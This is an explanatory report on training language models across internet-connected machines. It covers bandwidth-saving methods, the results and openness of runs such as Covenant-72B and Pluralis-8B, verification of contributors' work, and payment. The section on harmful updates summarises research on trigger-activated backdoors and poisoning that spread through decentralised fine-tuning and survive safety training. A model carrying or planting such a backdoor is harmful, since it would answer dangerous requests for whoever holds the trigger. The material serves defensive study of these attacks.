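Several machines hold copies of each stage, so the copies' weights have to stay close to one another. One block of layers in Agora's model has about 310 million weights, or 10 gigabits, and most contributors held four blocks. Averaging a single block over a 200 Mbit/s link would take up to a minute.

Agora's copies instead average 5% of their weights every 20 steps, taking a different 5% each time, so every weight is averaged once every 400 steps. The machines keep training while the averaging runs in the background. Weights change slowly, so a slightly old average is still useful. This would not work well with gradients, which vary sharply from step to step.

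Letting the machines continue during averaging causes two problems. A weight may have changed by the time its average comes back, and overwriting it would erase that progress. Suppose a weight was 2.00 when the averaging began, the average is 2.10, and the machine has since changed its own copy to 2.05. Agora adds the difference between the average and the starting value, 0.10, to the current value, giving 2.15. The copies also differ slightly between averages, so the machine that made a calculation must also compute its gradient. In a test with a smaller model, letting any available copy compute the gradient resulted in a loss about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps.

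Machines don't all have to take part in every average. In another test, training slowed noticeably only when fewer than about 85% of the expected machines took part. Faster machines got more work, and training tolerated differences of up to ten to one. But contributors only sent their weights and received the result. Pluralis's own machines did the averaging, because a contributor who left halfway through would have spoiled part of the average for everyone.

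### Why reinforcement learning suits slow networks

Reinforcement learning, which refines a model after pre-training, is easier to divide among distant machines. Many machines can generate answers to problems and have a program score the answers, while a small group with fast connections updates the weights. Because answers are text, even one of 10,000 tokens takes up only about 40 kilobytes, which a 60 Mbit/s connection can send in a few milliseconds.

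The machines that generate answers still need new versions of the model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 32 billion weights is 64 gigabytes, which takes about 43 minutes to download at 200 Mbit/s. Asynchronous reinforcement learning lets the machines keep generating answers with an older version during the download, often one that is two to five updates behind, according to Epoch AI.

Generating answers also takes more processor time than learning from them, because the model has to produce one token after another. Some answers are useless, because this kind of training compares several answers to the same problem and the model can't learn from them if they all get the same score. In INTELLECT-2, a run in which the company Prime Intellect refined a model with 32 billion weights, generating answers took four times as much computation as updating the model. Most of the work could therefore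 go to machines with slow links. But somebody still has to pre-train the model, and whoever runs the small group of machines that updates it keeps a central role.

### Combinations that remain untested

Most of these methods reduce different kinds of traffic, so in principle engineers could combine them, but the tests so far are small. Sarfi and colleagues combined SparseLoCo with Streaming DiLoCo, which exchanges one group of layers at a time. On a model of 1 billion weights with eight nodes, this cut the largest burst of data to a third without raising the loss, though the total amount of data stayed the same. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) applies SparseLoCo separately to each stage of a model that is split between machines.

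Neither of the two large runs shows whether consumer cards could train a 70-billion-weight model in pieces while using SparseLoCo's compression. Covenant-72B compressed its updates heavily, but each participant needed enough data-centre chips to hold a full copy of the model. Agora split its model between much cheaper cards, but the model was about an eighth of the size, and it used a different kind of averaging to keep its copies in sync. Splitting the model and compressing the updates may each do little harm alone, but the harm could add up when they are combined.

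Epoch AI is optimistic, although it expects some combinations of techniques to fail. It starts from INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run of about 6 × 10²² FLOP that used DiLoCo and 8-bit numbers. Halving the bits per value and sending only a quarter of the values would theoretically allow a model eight times larger. Because a larger model also needs more text, training it would take about 64 times the computation. Exchanging updates while training continues could double the model's size again and quadruple the computation. The estimate leaves out the bits needed to record which quarter of the values a node sent, which would take almost as much space as the values. However, Covenant-72B compressed its updates much more than this and still produced a working model.

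Together, these gains would allow a training run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the 10²⁶ that the largest runs probably passed in 2025. Epoch AI thinks further improvements could close the technical gap, and that these networks will have more trouble finding enough computing power than enough bandwidth.

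## What have open training runs achieved, and how open were they?

Since 2024, several companies have trained language models on machines connected by ordinary internet links. Covenant-72B, the largest model any of them has trained at length, does about as well on standard tests as a model Meta released in 2023. Some of these runs accepted only machines from an approved list, and the ones the companies called permissionless had entry conditions few people could meet.

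### Seven runs compared

Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2, and Nous Research organised Consilience 40B. Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays crypto tokens for AI work. *Agora* describes the Pluralis-8B run. Then, in the summer of 2026, the company Macrocosmos tested a model with 100 billion weights, described in *Orion-100B* by its researcher Cruz, and an open contest on Bittensor produced the model described in dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*.

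Most of the FLOP figures below are estimates from the number of weights and tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, and computing the gradient takes about four more. For Covenant-72B, that gives:

6 × 72 billion weights × 1.1 trillion tokens ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

| Run | Weights | Text tokens | FLOP | Participants | Who could join | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
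| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 nodes at once | Approved list | 32.7% |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | – | – | Over 800 nodes | Anyone, to generate answers | – |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | – | Approved list | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 peers, 20 counted at once | Anyone with eight B200 chips | 67.1% |
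| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 330 nodes, about 60 at once | Screened applicants, when there was room | – |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 rented chips | Nobody outside the project | – |
| Teutonic-I (2026) | 8.6 billion | – | – | 2,163 contests | Anyone with a better version | 75.3% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and Consilience 40B did no better. It used almost five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven tests reported in *Covenant-72B*. Unlike the other runs, INTELLECT-2 refined an existing model, QwQ-32B, with reinforcement learning.

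Orion-100B has the most weights but had by far the least training. It was trained on about 0.01 tokens per weight, compared with about 15 for Covenant-72B. Macrocosmos rented the 48 chips in five American data centres and stopped after two days because of the cost. Cruz presents the run as a test of the system, which trained at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. The run provides useful evidence about speed, but it was too short to produce a useful model.

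### How good is Covenant-72B?

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a model of almost the same size from July 2023, scored 65.6%, and K2, a model with 65 billion weights trained in an ordinary data centre, scored 65.5%. But MMLU is one of Covenant-72B's better results. It beat LLaMA-2-70B on only two of the seven tests and K2 on three, although it was never more than six percentage points behind. It also took less computation to train than either model. By the same estimate as above, LLaMA-2-70B took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP and K2 about 5.5 × 10²³.

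These comparisons can't isolate how much performance was lost by training over the internet. Covenant AI used a collection of web text that researchers had filtered after LLaMA-2 came out, and it ended training on 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material, about a quarter of them instructions. Better text may have made up for losses from the heavily compressed updates. *Covenant-72B* acknowledges that the data and training methods differ. Settling the matter would require a matched run, which Sarfi and colleagues considered too expensive.

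The model is dated by 2026 standards. *ImportAI 449* (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes it as a standard model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. For a network of about twenty loosely connected peers, it is still a large advance on INTELLECT-1.

Covenant AI had planned to reduce the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, on a fixed schedule. It had too few peers to reach the target number of tokens on that schedule, so it held the rate steady for 13,500 steps in the middle of the run. When the loss stopped improving late in the run, the company made the shared updates smaller to lower it further.

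The company reports 94.5% utilisation, the share of each round that peers spent computing, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1. But the 94.5% includes time spent on updates that the network didn't use. It used only 16.9 of the 24.4 updates it received in an average round, so if all the peers had similar hardware, about 65% of the machine time went into updates that changed the model.

### What Pluralis-8B achieved

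Pluralis-8B is a much smaller model, but contributors needed only one graphics card to take part. Between 14 May and 23 June 2026, 330 contributor nodes belonging to 176 operators helped process 500 billion tokens. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Around step 40,000, a large group left at once. This briefly disrupted training, but the loss recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. Ordinary training software would have stopped and restarted from a saved copy.

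The network processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations that its graphics cards could in theory perform. This was 63% of what a cluster of Nvidia H100s achieves with Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. The 63% can't be compared with Covenant AI's 94.5%, which measures how peers spent their time rather than how well the run used its hardware. It also excludes the computers that ran the 745 coordinating programs, which needed no graphics cards.

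Outsiders supplied less of the computation than the number of nodes suggests. Pluralis kept the first and last of the model's seven stages for itself. Those two stages had 30% of the network's computing capacity but did about 44% of the computation, because they were busier than the rest. This estimate multiplies each stage's capacity by the share of it that did useful work, using figures *Agora* reports for a stable part of the run. Outsiders therefore did at most 56%, and probably less than half, because Pluralis also ran four machines in each of the five middle stages. Pluralis trained the model alone for the first 5,000 of the 60,000 steps.

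### What the reference run controls for

*Agora* evaluates the model by its training loss, which ended at 2.41, and gives no exam scores. The centralised reference run used the same restricted layers, text and 5% averaging, and its loss was slightly lower. The gap between the two loss curves therefore reflects the internet run's mixed hardware, changing membership and missed averages, but not the effect of restricting the layers or of the averaging method.

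Pluralis tested the restriction separately on a model of about 1 billion weights, and the loss matched that of a centralised reference for about 10,000 steps. But *Agora* does not make clear whether the reference also had the restriction, and all the runs in that test used the 5% averaging.

The main reference also stopped after 27,000 steps, before the worst disruptions at around steps 40,000 and 50,000, so there is no centralised curve for judging whether they did lasting harm. Pluralis-8B stopped before the end of its learning-rate schedule, which ran to 154,900 steps. Models usually improve as the learning rate falls towards the end of the schedule, so the final loss may understate what the method can do.

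### Anyone may apply, but who can take part?

Covenant-72B did not restrict participation to an approved list, but each peer needed eight B200 GPUs. According to Cruz, these rent for about $50 an hour in total, or $36,000 for a 30-day month. Cruz therefore calls the run permissionless "in the protocol sense but emphatically not in the participation sense". Cruz is a competitor, but the rental price supports this judgement.

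Peers that could afford the hardware still had to get their work accepted. The network combined at most 20 updates per round, and Covenant AI deliberately kept a few more than 20 peers active so that spares could replace any that dropped out. At least 70 peer identities contributed over the run. *Covenant-72B* treats this as a minimum number of participants because identities can change hands, but one operator could also have held several.

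Pluralis made the opposite choice about hardware, admitting consumer and workstation cards and one data-centre card, the L40S. It turned away more powerful cards, partly to show that the system could work without them. Even so, the median node had 504 gigabytes of memory and a download speed of 703 Mbit/s, which suggests that many of the machines were servers or rented machines rather than home computers. By the end of the run, the L40S was the most common card.

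The greater obstacle was the limit of 60 contributors at a time, which the run reached within two days. Of the 612 clients that tried to join, counted by internet address, 208 got in. A client could retry thousands of times, and together they sent 3.3 million requests, of which 695 succeeded. Half of the clients that got in had waited 5.8 hours or longer, and the longest wait was 11 days. Many of the 404 that never got in stopped trying within minutes, so not all of their operators were determined to take part.

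Pluralis had technical reasons to limit the number of machines. The machines found one another through a directory spread across the network, and using it took nine to ten times as long once contributors joined. More copies of a stage are also harder to keep in sync. Pluralis chose not to add machines even to its own last stage, which was slowing the others, because it expected the harm to training to outweigh the gain in speed.

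In June 2025 Macrocosmos launched a run for a model of 15 billion weights that anyone could join. Cruz writes that the system "fell over almost immediately" from overload and deliberate attacks. The company went back to a model a tenth of that size and ran hundreds of controlled experiments. For Orion-100B, it then used only machines it had rented itself, and it lists open participation as a later step.

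These limits are an important difference from the early internet, where a new website gave people one more reason to go online without taking another site's place. Once Pluralis-8B was full, a newcomer generally had to wait for someone to leave, and a twenty-first peer in Covenant-72B could contribute only by displacing another.

### Who received the value and made the rules?

Covenant AI published the finished weights, along with versions from earlier in the run, under the permissive Apache licence. Anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify the model, whether or not they helped train it, and the weights will remain available whatever happens to the network. Contributors also earned crypto tokens. The run therefore does well on the second test, who receives the value.

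Pluralis instead wants the weights to stay divided among the contributors, so that nobody can take the model away and the network can charge for its use. *Agora* claims that "no single party ever possesses the full weights". This was true of the contributors, who each held one stage, but it can't have been true of Pluralis, which had machines in all seven. Those machines regularly saved copies of the stages to cloud storage, so the company had everything it needed to assemble the model. Contributors received a score and a rank on a public dashboard for their work.

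Neither run does well on the third test, which is who can change the rules. Covenant AI changed the learning rate, the size of the shared updates and the mix of text during the run, and its paper mentions no role for the peers in those decisions. Somebody has to make such choices quickly when training stalls, and a vote among 20 anonymous peers might not improve them, but the peers' only real protection was that they could leave.

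Pluralis had more direct control. Its admission service could change the hardware requirements, the limit on numbers and the speed of admission during the run. Each contributor held a short-lived credential, and Pluralis could remove a machine by declining to renew its credential. *Agora* acknowledges that "this run was not decentralized" and that it needed particular Pluralis machines. If the company had switched off its first stage, training would have stopped.

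Covenant-72B depended less on its organiser's machines and more on Cloudflare, which owned the cloud storage through which peers exchanged updates. The storage made it easy for peers with different connections to cooperate, but the run could have halted if the service had failed or Cloudflare had closed the peers' accounts. The organiser could presumably have moved to another storage company, as a website can change its host.

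### A contest instead of a shared run

Teutonic, which replaced Covenant AI's system on the same part of Bittensor, avoids slow links by having participants train separately instead of together. Anyone can download the current best model, improve it on their own hardware with any method and any text, and submit the result. An evaluator runs both versions on the same passages and replaces the old one only if the new one predicts them better by a set margin. Between June and August 2026, 203 of 2,163 submitted models passed this test.

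The best of them, Teutonic-I, scored 75.3% on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B, though it has only about an eighth as many weights. dendriteholdings warns that nobody has reproduced the scores. Its page does not identify any of the twelve datasets used in the contest or indicate whether anyone checked the training text for exam questions. The amount of computation is also unknown because each challenger trained in private.

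In principle, a single company with a good data centre could have made most of the improvements to Teutonic-I. The run is therefore evidence that an open contest can produce a good small model, but it is little evidence of whether strangers can pool their machines. It allows the most freedom in methods of the seven runs, but it is also the most restrictive about whose work counts, since a losing challenger's training adds nothing to the model. According to *Teutonic is live*, an article on the Bittensor enthusiast site TAO Daily, the reigning model's owner also received the whole reward.

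The same article quotes Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves, known online as Const, promising to train a model with a trillion weights. The next model in the series has 110 billion, about a ninth as many, and uses about 7.3 billion of them for each token. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes an untrained starting version with random weights. Because so few weights are active at once, the model would need to train on nearly 11 trillion tokens to match the computation used for Covenant-72B.

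### Epoch AI's forecast and the year since

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest pre-training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. But their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of about four each year. At that rate, it would close in about five years, though Epoch AI estimates five and a half, or mid-2031.

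The 20-fold rate may be too high. It comes from a 600,000-fold increase since 2020, and over five full years that would be only 14-fold a year. At that rate, the wait would be about six and a half years.

Epoch AI also asked whether the networks could find enough hardware to keep growing. The largest data centres each held less than 2% of the world's AI compute, so a lot of capacity elsewhere might in theory be idle at any time, but a network of strangers could attract only a fraction of it. Judging by Folding@home's volunteers and Bitcoin's miners, Epoch AI thought that training networks might grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, enough to sustain the trend for three to six years. It concluded that the networks were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

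The networks may have started further behind than this suggests. Epoch AI put the effective speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. The batch sizes and timings in *Covenant-72B* imply a speed of only about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, with twenty peers processing about 236 million tokens in a round of just over 21 minutes. At that speed, the network is more than 3,000 times slower than the data centre. Epoch AI's higher figure may reflect what the chips could do in theory.

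So far, 2026 has been well below the trend. Twenty-fold growth from the top of the 2025 range would require a run of about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year. Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, falls inside the 2025 range and was already under way when Epoch AI published its forecast. Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B both used less computation. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports that four nodes trained a model of 176 billion weights over the internet, but this was a demonstration, and the number of weights doesn't show how much training took place. No published internet run appears to have used more computation than Covenant-72B.

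Even among open projects, the largest runs do not depend on strangers' machines. Marin, which is training a model on donated chips, planned for about five times the computation of Covenant-72B, according to the figures in Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, the gap has widened from 1,000-fold to about 5,000-fold. The trend rests on few runs and tends to move in jumps, so one slow year doesn't disprove it. A single well-funded project could restore it, but would need far more hardware than any network has yet attracted. At the speed implied by Covenant-72B's figures, a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take nearly five years.

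## How can a network check work done by strangers?

A network that recruits strangers' machines needs some way to tell whether they did the work. Many open networks pay for contributions, which gives people a reason to fake them, and deliberate attacks helped bring down the run that Macrocosmos opened to everyone in 2025. The internet had an easier problem, because a receiver can check a packet against the checksum that came with it, with very little computation, and get another copy if they don't match. A gradient is a list of billions of numbers with no original to compare it with, and a made-up list can look much like one that took twenty minutes to compute.

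Participants can cheat in several ways. Free-riders claim credit for work they didn't do, for example by copying another participant's update. In a Sybil attack, one person registers many false identities to collect extra rewards or outvote honest participants. Poisoners submit work that damages the model or gives it hidden behaviour. A network can deter free-riders by making cheating unprofitable, because they want money, but a poisoner may be willing to lose it.

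### Repeating the work

The obvious check is to have a second machine do the same task and compare the results. This at least doubles the computation, and the results may differ even when both machines do the task correctly, because computers round their results as they go. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Graphics cards of different types add numbers in different orders, and over billions of additions the differences can change a model's answer.

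A network can save money by repeating only a random sample of tasks, if participants put down a deposit that they lose when a check exposes them. Suppose that faking a task gains a cheat 1 dollar and that the network catches 5% of fakes. The cheat gains 1 dollar 95% of the time and loses the deposit, D, the other 5%. Cheating loses money on average if

0.05 × D > 0.95 × 1, or D > 19 dollars

If the network caught only 1% of fakes, the deposit would have to exceed 99 dollars. Fewer checks therefore require larger deposits, which some honest people can't afford. Deposits also make Sybil attacks more expensive if every identity needs its own. They do little against a poisoner whose reward comes from outside the network. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) points out that some attacks can do serious damage within a few training steps, so random checks may also come too late.

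### Scoring an update by its effect

Covenant-72B used Gauntlet, a system described in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025). Gauntlet judges an update by its effect on the model instead of repeating the work. A validator measures the model's loss on a random sample of text, applies a scaled-down version of one peer's update, and measures the loss again. The resulting scores vary widely from round to round, so the validator uses them only to rank the peers it has just tested. It then builds a long-term rating for each peer from these rankings, much as chess players get ratings from their games.

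To catch copying, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own text to train on in each round. Suppose an update lowers the loss from 2.50 to 2.46 on the peer's assigned text but only to 2.48 on other text. The peer probably did train on its assignment, so the validator records +1. A copied update has no advantage on the assigned text, so it gets −1 about as often as +1, and its average stays near zero. Gauntlet multiplies the peer's rating by this average, which leaves a persistent copier with almost no score. One person who submits the same update under two names has the same problem, because the two names have different assignments. The payment formula also squares the scores, so ten graphics cards should earn more as one strong peer than as ten weak ones.

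Validators check many more peers with tests that take less computation. They check whether a peer's update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether a few of the peer's weights match their own. An update with enormous numbers could swamp everyone else's in the average, so in Gauntlet's first run, which trained a model of 1.2 billion weights, the software rescaled all updates to the same overall size. *Covenant-72B* describes a similar adjustment based on the median size.

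Judging results lets peers do better than their instructions require. In the first half of the 1.2-billion-weight run, the loss fell faster than in a centralised comparison, and Lidin and colleagues suggest that some peers were processing extra text or had improved their settings. But each round combined 15 updates and validators could fully evaluate only five peers, so at least ten updates went into the model without a full evaluation that round. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious peer might escape scoring altogether, or do harm once before its score falls.

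Gauntlet needs an update to a whole model, which the machines in a pipeline don't produce. SENTINEL, which Pluralis researchers designed for pipelines, places verifier machines between the stages. They compare each worker's output with a running average for its stage and ban workers that deviate too often. In tests with a quarter of the workers malicious, the most damaging attack raised the final loss from 3.82 to 11.76 without SENTINEL and did no measurable harm with it. In four other tests, SENTINEL caught none of the attackers, and the loss ended 0.07 to 0.17 higher than normal. Dolatabadi and colleagues call the effect of undetected attackers negligible, which seems to understate it.

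### Fingerprints of inference

A provider that sells answers through an inference network might run a smaller model than it advertises, round the numbers more coarsely to save money, or add hidden instructions to the prompt. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes that providers supply a fingerprint of the calculation. Once every 32 tokens, the provider's software takes the 128 largest values in the model's last layer and packs them, with their positions, into 258 bytes. Rounding affects the largest values least. A checker who has the same model runs the finished text through it and compares the values.

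Checking is much faster than generating, because the checker already has the whole text and can process all the tokens at once. For a model with 13 billion weights, making the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token and checking took 81 milliseconds. Prime Intellect, where most of TOPLOC's designers work, used the method in INTELLECT-2 to check answers from outside machines.

TOPLOC made no errors in its tests. Honest runs on different graphics cards and software differed noticeably from the checker's values in at most 28 of the 128 places, while runs with a secretly altered prompt differed in at least 67. The limit for passing was 38. Ong and colleagues set their limits after looking at the errors in some of these tests, which makes the perfect score less impressive, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide. TOPLOC can't tell whether a cheaper model chose the words before the advertised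 model processed them. It may also miss slight retraining, and it has trouble distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

A customer who gives the same task to two providers can accept the answer if they agree. If they don't, a referee has to work out who is wrong, preferably without redoing the whole task. Each provider supplies hashes of its intermediate results, which are short codes that change if any of the numbers change. The referee compares the two hashes from the halfway point. If they match, the results first differ in the second half, and if not, in the first. The referee then repeats this within that half. For a task with a million operations, about 20 rounds are enough to find the first operation where the results differ, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The referee can then compute that operation itself.

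*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) adapts this idea to AI. It compares many checkpoints at a time instead of halving the disputed range, so it needs fewer rounds. It first finds the training step where the providers diverged and then the operation within that step. With 20 checkpoints at each level, a provider has to rerun less than 6% of the training to settle a dispute. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

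Verde works only if honest machines get bit-for-bit identical results, so its designers, most of them at Gensyn, wrote a library that fixes the order in which numbers are added. The library made training a model with 1 billion weights take 67% longer on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, and 374% longer on the weaker T4. With two providers running the same job, checking takes 3.3 to 9.5 times the ordinary computation in total. The 2025 version also handled only programs that ran on a single graphics card, whereas every peer in Covenant-72B used at least eight.

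### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter, known as a trusted execution environment. The chip signs a statement of which software it is running, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer, and the customer checks the signature. Nobody has to repeat anything, so the cost is low, though measurements of it vary:

| Test | Chip | Cost of secure mode |
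|---|---|---|
| Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | 4–8% less throughput |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) | H100 | About 21–30% longer waits |
| Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | B200 | 1–3% less throughput if well configured, 30–40% with standard software |

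Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of service, so their lowest figures deserve some caution. Even their highest figures are far below the overhead of doing the work twice. But these are data-centre chips, and consumer graphics cards generally lack the feature. An open network that required it would exclude most of the idle hardware that advocates hope to use, and participants would need Nvidia's signature to join.

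### Cryptographic proofs

A provider can also prove mathematically that it ran a given calculation. Its software turns the calculation into a large set of equations and produces a proof that would almost certainly fail the checker's test if any equation were false. The checker doesn't need the same hardware as the provider and doesn't have to trust it. However, Arun and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that making the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token on a model with 7 billion weights.

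The time and money needed to produce these proofs have fallen very quickly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proofs that take 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation. For a model with 32 billion weights and a text of 4,096 tokens, one graphics card produced the proof in 92.5 seconds, or about 0.02 seconds per token, at a cost of 6.4 cents. The proof is about 141 megabytes, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds.

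Sable's proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, since rounding would otherwise interfere with the proofs. This version's most likely next token matches the original's only 86.3% of the time, although in tests with newer models the two versions score similarly on exams. Sable doesn't keep the weights secret, so it suits open-weight models. FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg compares with Sable, hides the weights and has proofs of about 19 megabytes, but by default each proof checks only one token.

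Proving that somebody trained a model correctly is much harder. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a system that takes two to four minutes to prove one step of fine-tuning (the further training of a finished model), about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At this ratio, proving a 40-day run such as Pluralis-8B on the same hardware would take about 110 years. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids most of this work by proving only how well the finished model does on text that an auditor chooses, which takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. This can expose a false claim about quality, but it can't show who did the training or what they put into it.

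A network can also give up some certainty for speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to check work in milliseconds where an older proof system took 388 seconds, but the method relies on weaker assumptions than cryptography normally does.

### A good update can still do harm

An update that lowers the loss makes the model better at predicting text, but it may also plant a hidden behaviour. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev et al., 2026) tested whether a participant who held only one part of a small model could do this during fine-tuning. The model learned its intended task almost as well as usual, so its loss did not reveal the backdoor. But when a prompt contained a secret trigger, the model answered 94% of harmful requests, and it still answered about 60% after further safety training.

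Hidden behaviour can also spread to honest participants. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) ran a network of 16 participants, one of them malicious, who each trained on private data and averaged their updates with their neighbours'. The attacker's neighbours had no poisoned data, yet their models came to refuse 48–63% of requests containing the attacker's trigger, while otherwise behaving normally. The paper proposes a defence in which neighbours test how each update behaves and vote on whether to accept it. This cut the refusal rate on those requests to at most 2.2%. But the defence tests only for hidden refusals, and it needs an honest majority among every participant's neighbours, which a Sybil attacker would try to overturn.

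Both experiments show that Gauntlet's scores are weak evidence of safety, but they fine-tuned existing models, so they don't show how easily someone could do the same in a long pre-training run. Exact methods such as Verde and cryptographic proofs would stop a participant from departing from the assigned calculation. They wouldn't help where participants choose their own data, because a correct calculation on poisoned data passes the check.

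### Who checks the checkers?

All of these methods leave something that users have to take on trust.

| Method | Who checks | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet | Validators with crypto tokens at stake | The validators' scores and choice of peers |
| SENTINEL | Verifier machines between stages | The verifiers, the first and last stages, an all-honest warm-up period and a majority of workers in each stage |
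| TOPLOC | Anyone able to run the model | Whoever does the checking, unless users do it themselves |
| Verde | A referee with modest hardware | The referee and at least one provider |
| Secure hardware | Anyone who can verify the chip's signature | The chip maker and the design of the chip |
| Cryptographic proofs | Anyone | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof |

Gauntlet's validators risk losing tokens if they behave dishonestly, and Bittensor combines the scores of several validators. But in the 1.2-billion-weight run, the validator with the largest stake alone supplied the list of accepted peers and the official copies of the model. Lidin and colleagues describe this as a simplification that later versions could remove. Peers publish their updates where others can download them, so outsiders could rescore the updates and might notice a biased validator.

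Pluralis relied more on controlling who could join. According to *Agora*, the Authorizer is meant to verify that each new machine runs an unmodified copy of the company's software. The company therefore decides which software is acceptable. The check is also hard to enforce remotely, because people who control their own machines can often falsify reports of what is running on them. Secure hardware would make this much harder, but contributors would then have to trust the chip maker as well as Pluralis.

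Verde requires less trust than most methods because it needs only one honest provider. But if all the providers collude, the referee will accept a wrong answer, and providers who rent from the same data centre could share the same fault. The referee can be the customer or a program on a blockchain, which no single party controls. However, Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for such programs, has no built-in support for the decimal arithmetic that AI models use. Cryptographic proofs are the closest equivalent to the packet's checksum, because anyone can check one without needing to know who made it. For now they are practical for some inference but not for large training runs, where contributors still have to accept the judgement of a validator or an operator.

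## How are contributors paid, and who ends up owning and governing the network?

Strangers pooled their computers long before anyone tried to train a language model that way. Some volunteered to help scientists, and others mined Bitcoin for money. Most open AI networks have chosen to pay contributors, so they have to find the money and decide who has earned it, and they may not be able to afford to give the finished model away.

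### Volunteers and Bitcoin miners

In 1999, the University of California, Berkeley launched SETI@home, which used home computers to search recordings from a radio telescope for signals from other civilisations. Millions of people took part for credits and a place in a ranking. The project stopped sending out work in March 2020, just as people were joining Folding@home in large numbers to help with research on the new coronavirus. Folding@home simulates how proteins move, and at its peak that year it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined, according to Epoch AI. In 100 days, a network of that speed could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4.

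That is also about 30 times the speed implied by Covenant-72B's figures, though Folding@home's machines worked on separate tasks and didn't have to wait for one another. The network shrank again after the first months of the pandemic. Volunteers pay for their own electricity, and a project can lose them as soon as their interest moves elsewhere.

Bitcoin pays participants, called miners, in new bitcoins for adding batches of recent transactions, called blocks, to its ledger. Miners compete to add each block, and the winner is the first to find a number that, combined with the block, produces a hash below a set limit. They can only guess, so a miner's chance of winning is proportional to its guesses per second. Epoch AI values the miners' equipment at about $30 billion. It multiplied the network's speed, 943 exahashes (943 × 10¹⁸ guesses) per second, by $30 million, which one mining company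 gave as its cost for each exahash per second. The same money would build an AI data centre of about a gigawatt.

Payment attracted far more hardware than goodwill did, but it also changed who took part. People first mined on ordinary computers and then on graphics cards, but from 2013 specialised chips made both uncompetitive. These chips can only mine, so none of that $30 billion of equipment could train a model.

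Miners also formed pools. A miner working alone with a hundred-thousandth of the network's speed would win about one block every two years. Pools combine many miners' guesses and divide the winnings according to work done, which gives each miner a steady income. The pool's operator usually decides which transactions go into a block. In 2025, two pools, Foundry USA and AntPool, produced roughly half of all blocks. Miners can change pools within minutes, so an operator who abused this position could lose it quickly.

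Paid participants leave when the work stops paying. About every two weeks, Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of guessing so that a block takes ten minutes on average. On 14 November 2026 it cut the difficulty by 9.13% (NewsBTC, *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Falls 9.13%, Giving Active Miners Some Breathing Room*, 2026), which suggests that miners had switched off a lot of equipment. The new level still implies about 965 exahashes per second, so Epoch AI's estimate remains reasonable if the cost of each exahash hasn't changed much.

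### How Bittensor decides who did good work

Anyone can check a Bitcoin miner's winning number with one quick calculation. AI work can't be checked that quickly, so Bittensor, the network on which Covenant AI trained its model, pays people to judge it. Bittensor has 128 subnets, each a separate market for one kind of AI work, such as training a model or answering requests. A subnet's owner sets the task and the scoring method. Covenant AI used a method called Gauntlet. Miners do the work and validators score it. The network's currency, TAO, is limited to 21 million tokens, the same limit as Bitcoin's. Each subnet also has its own token, which people can buy with TAO.

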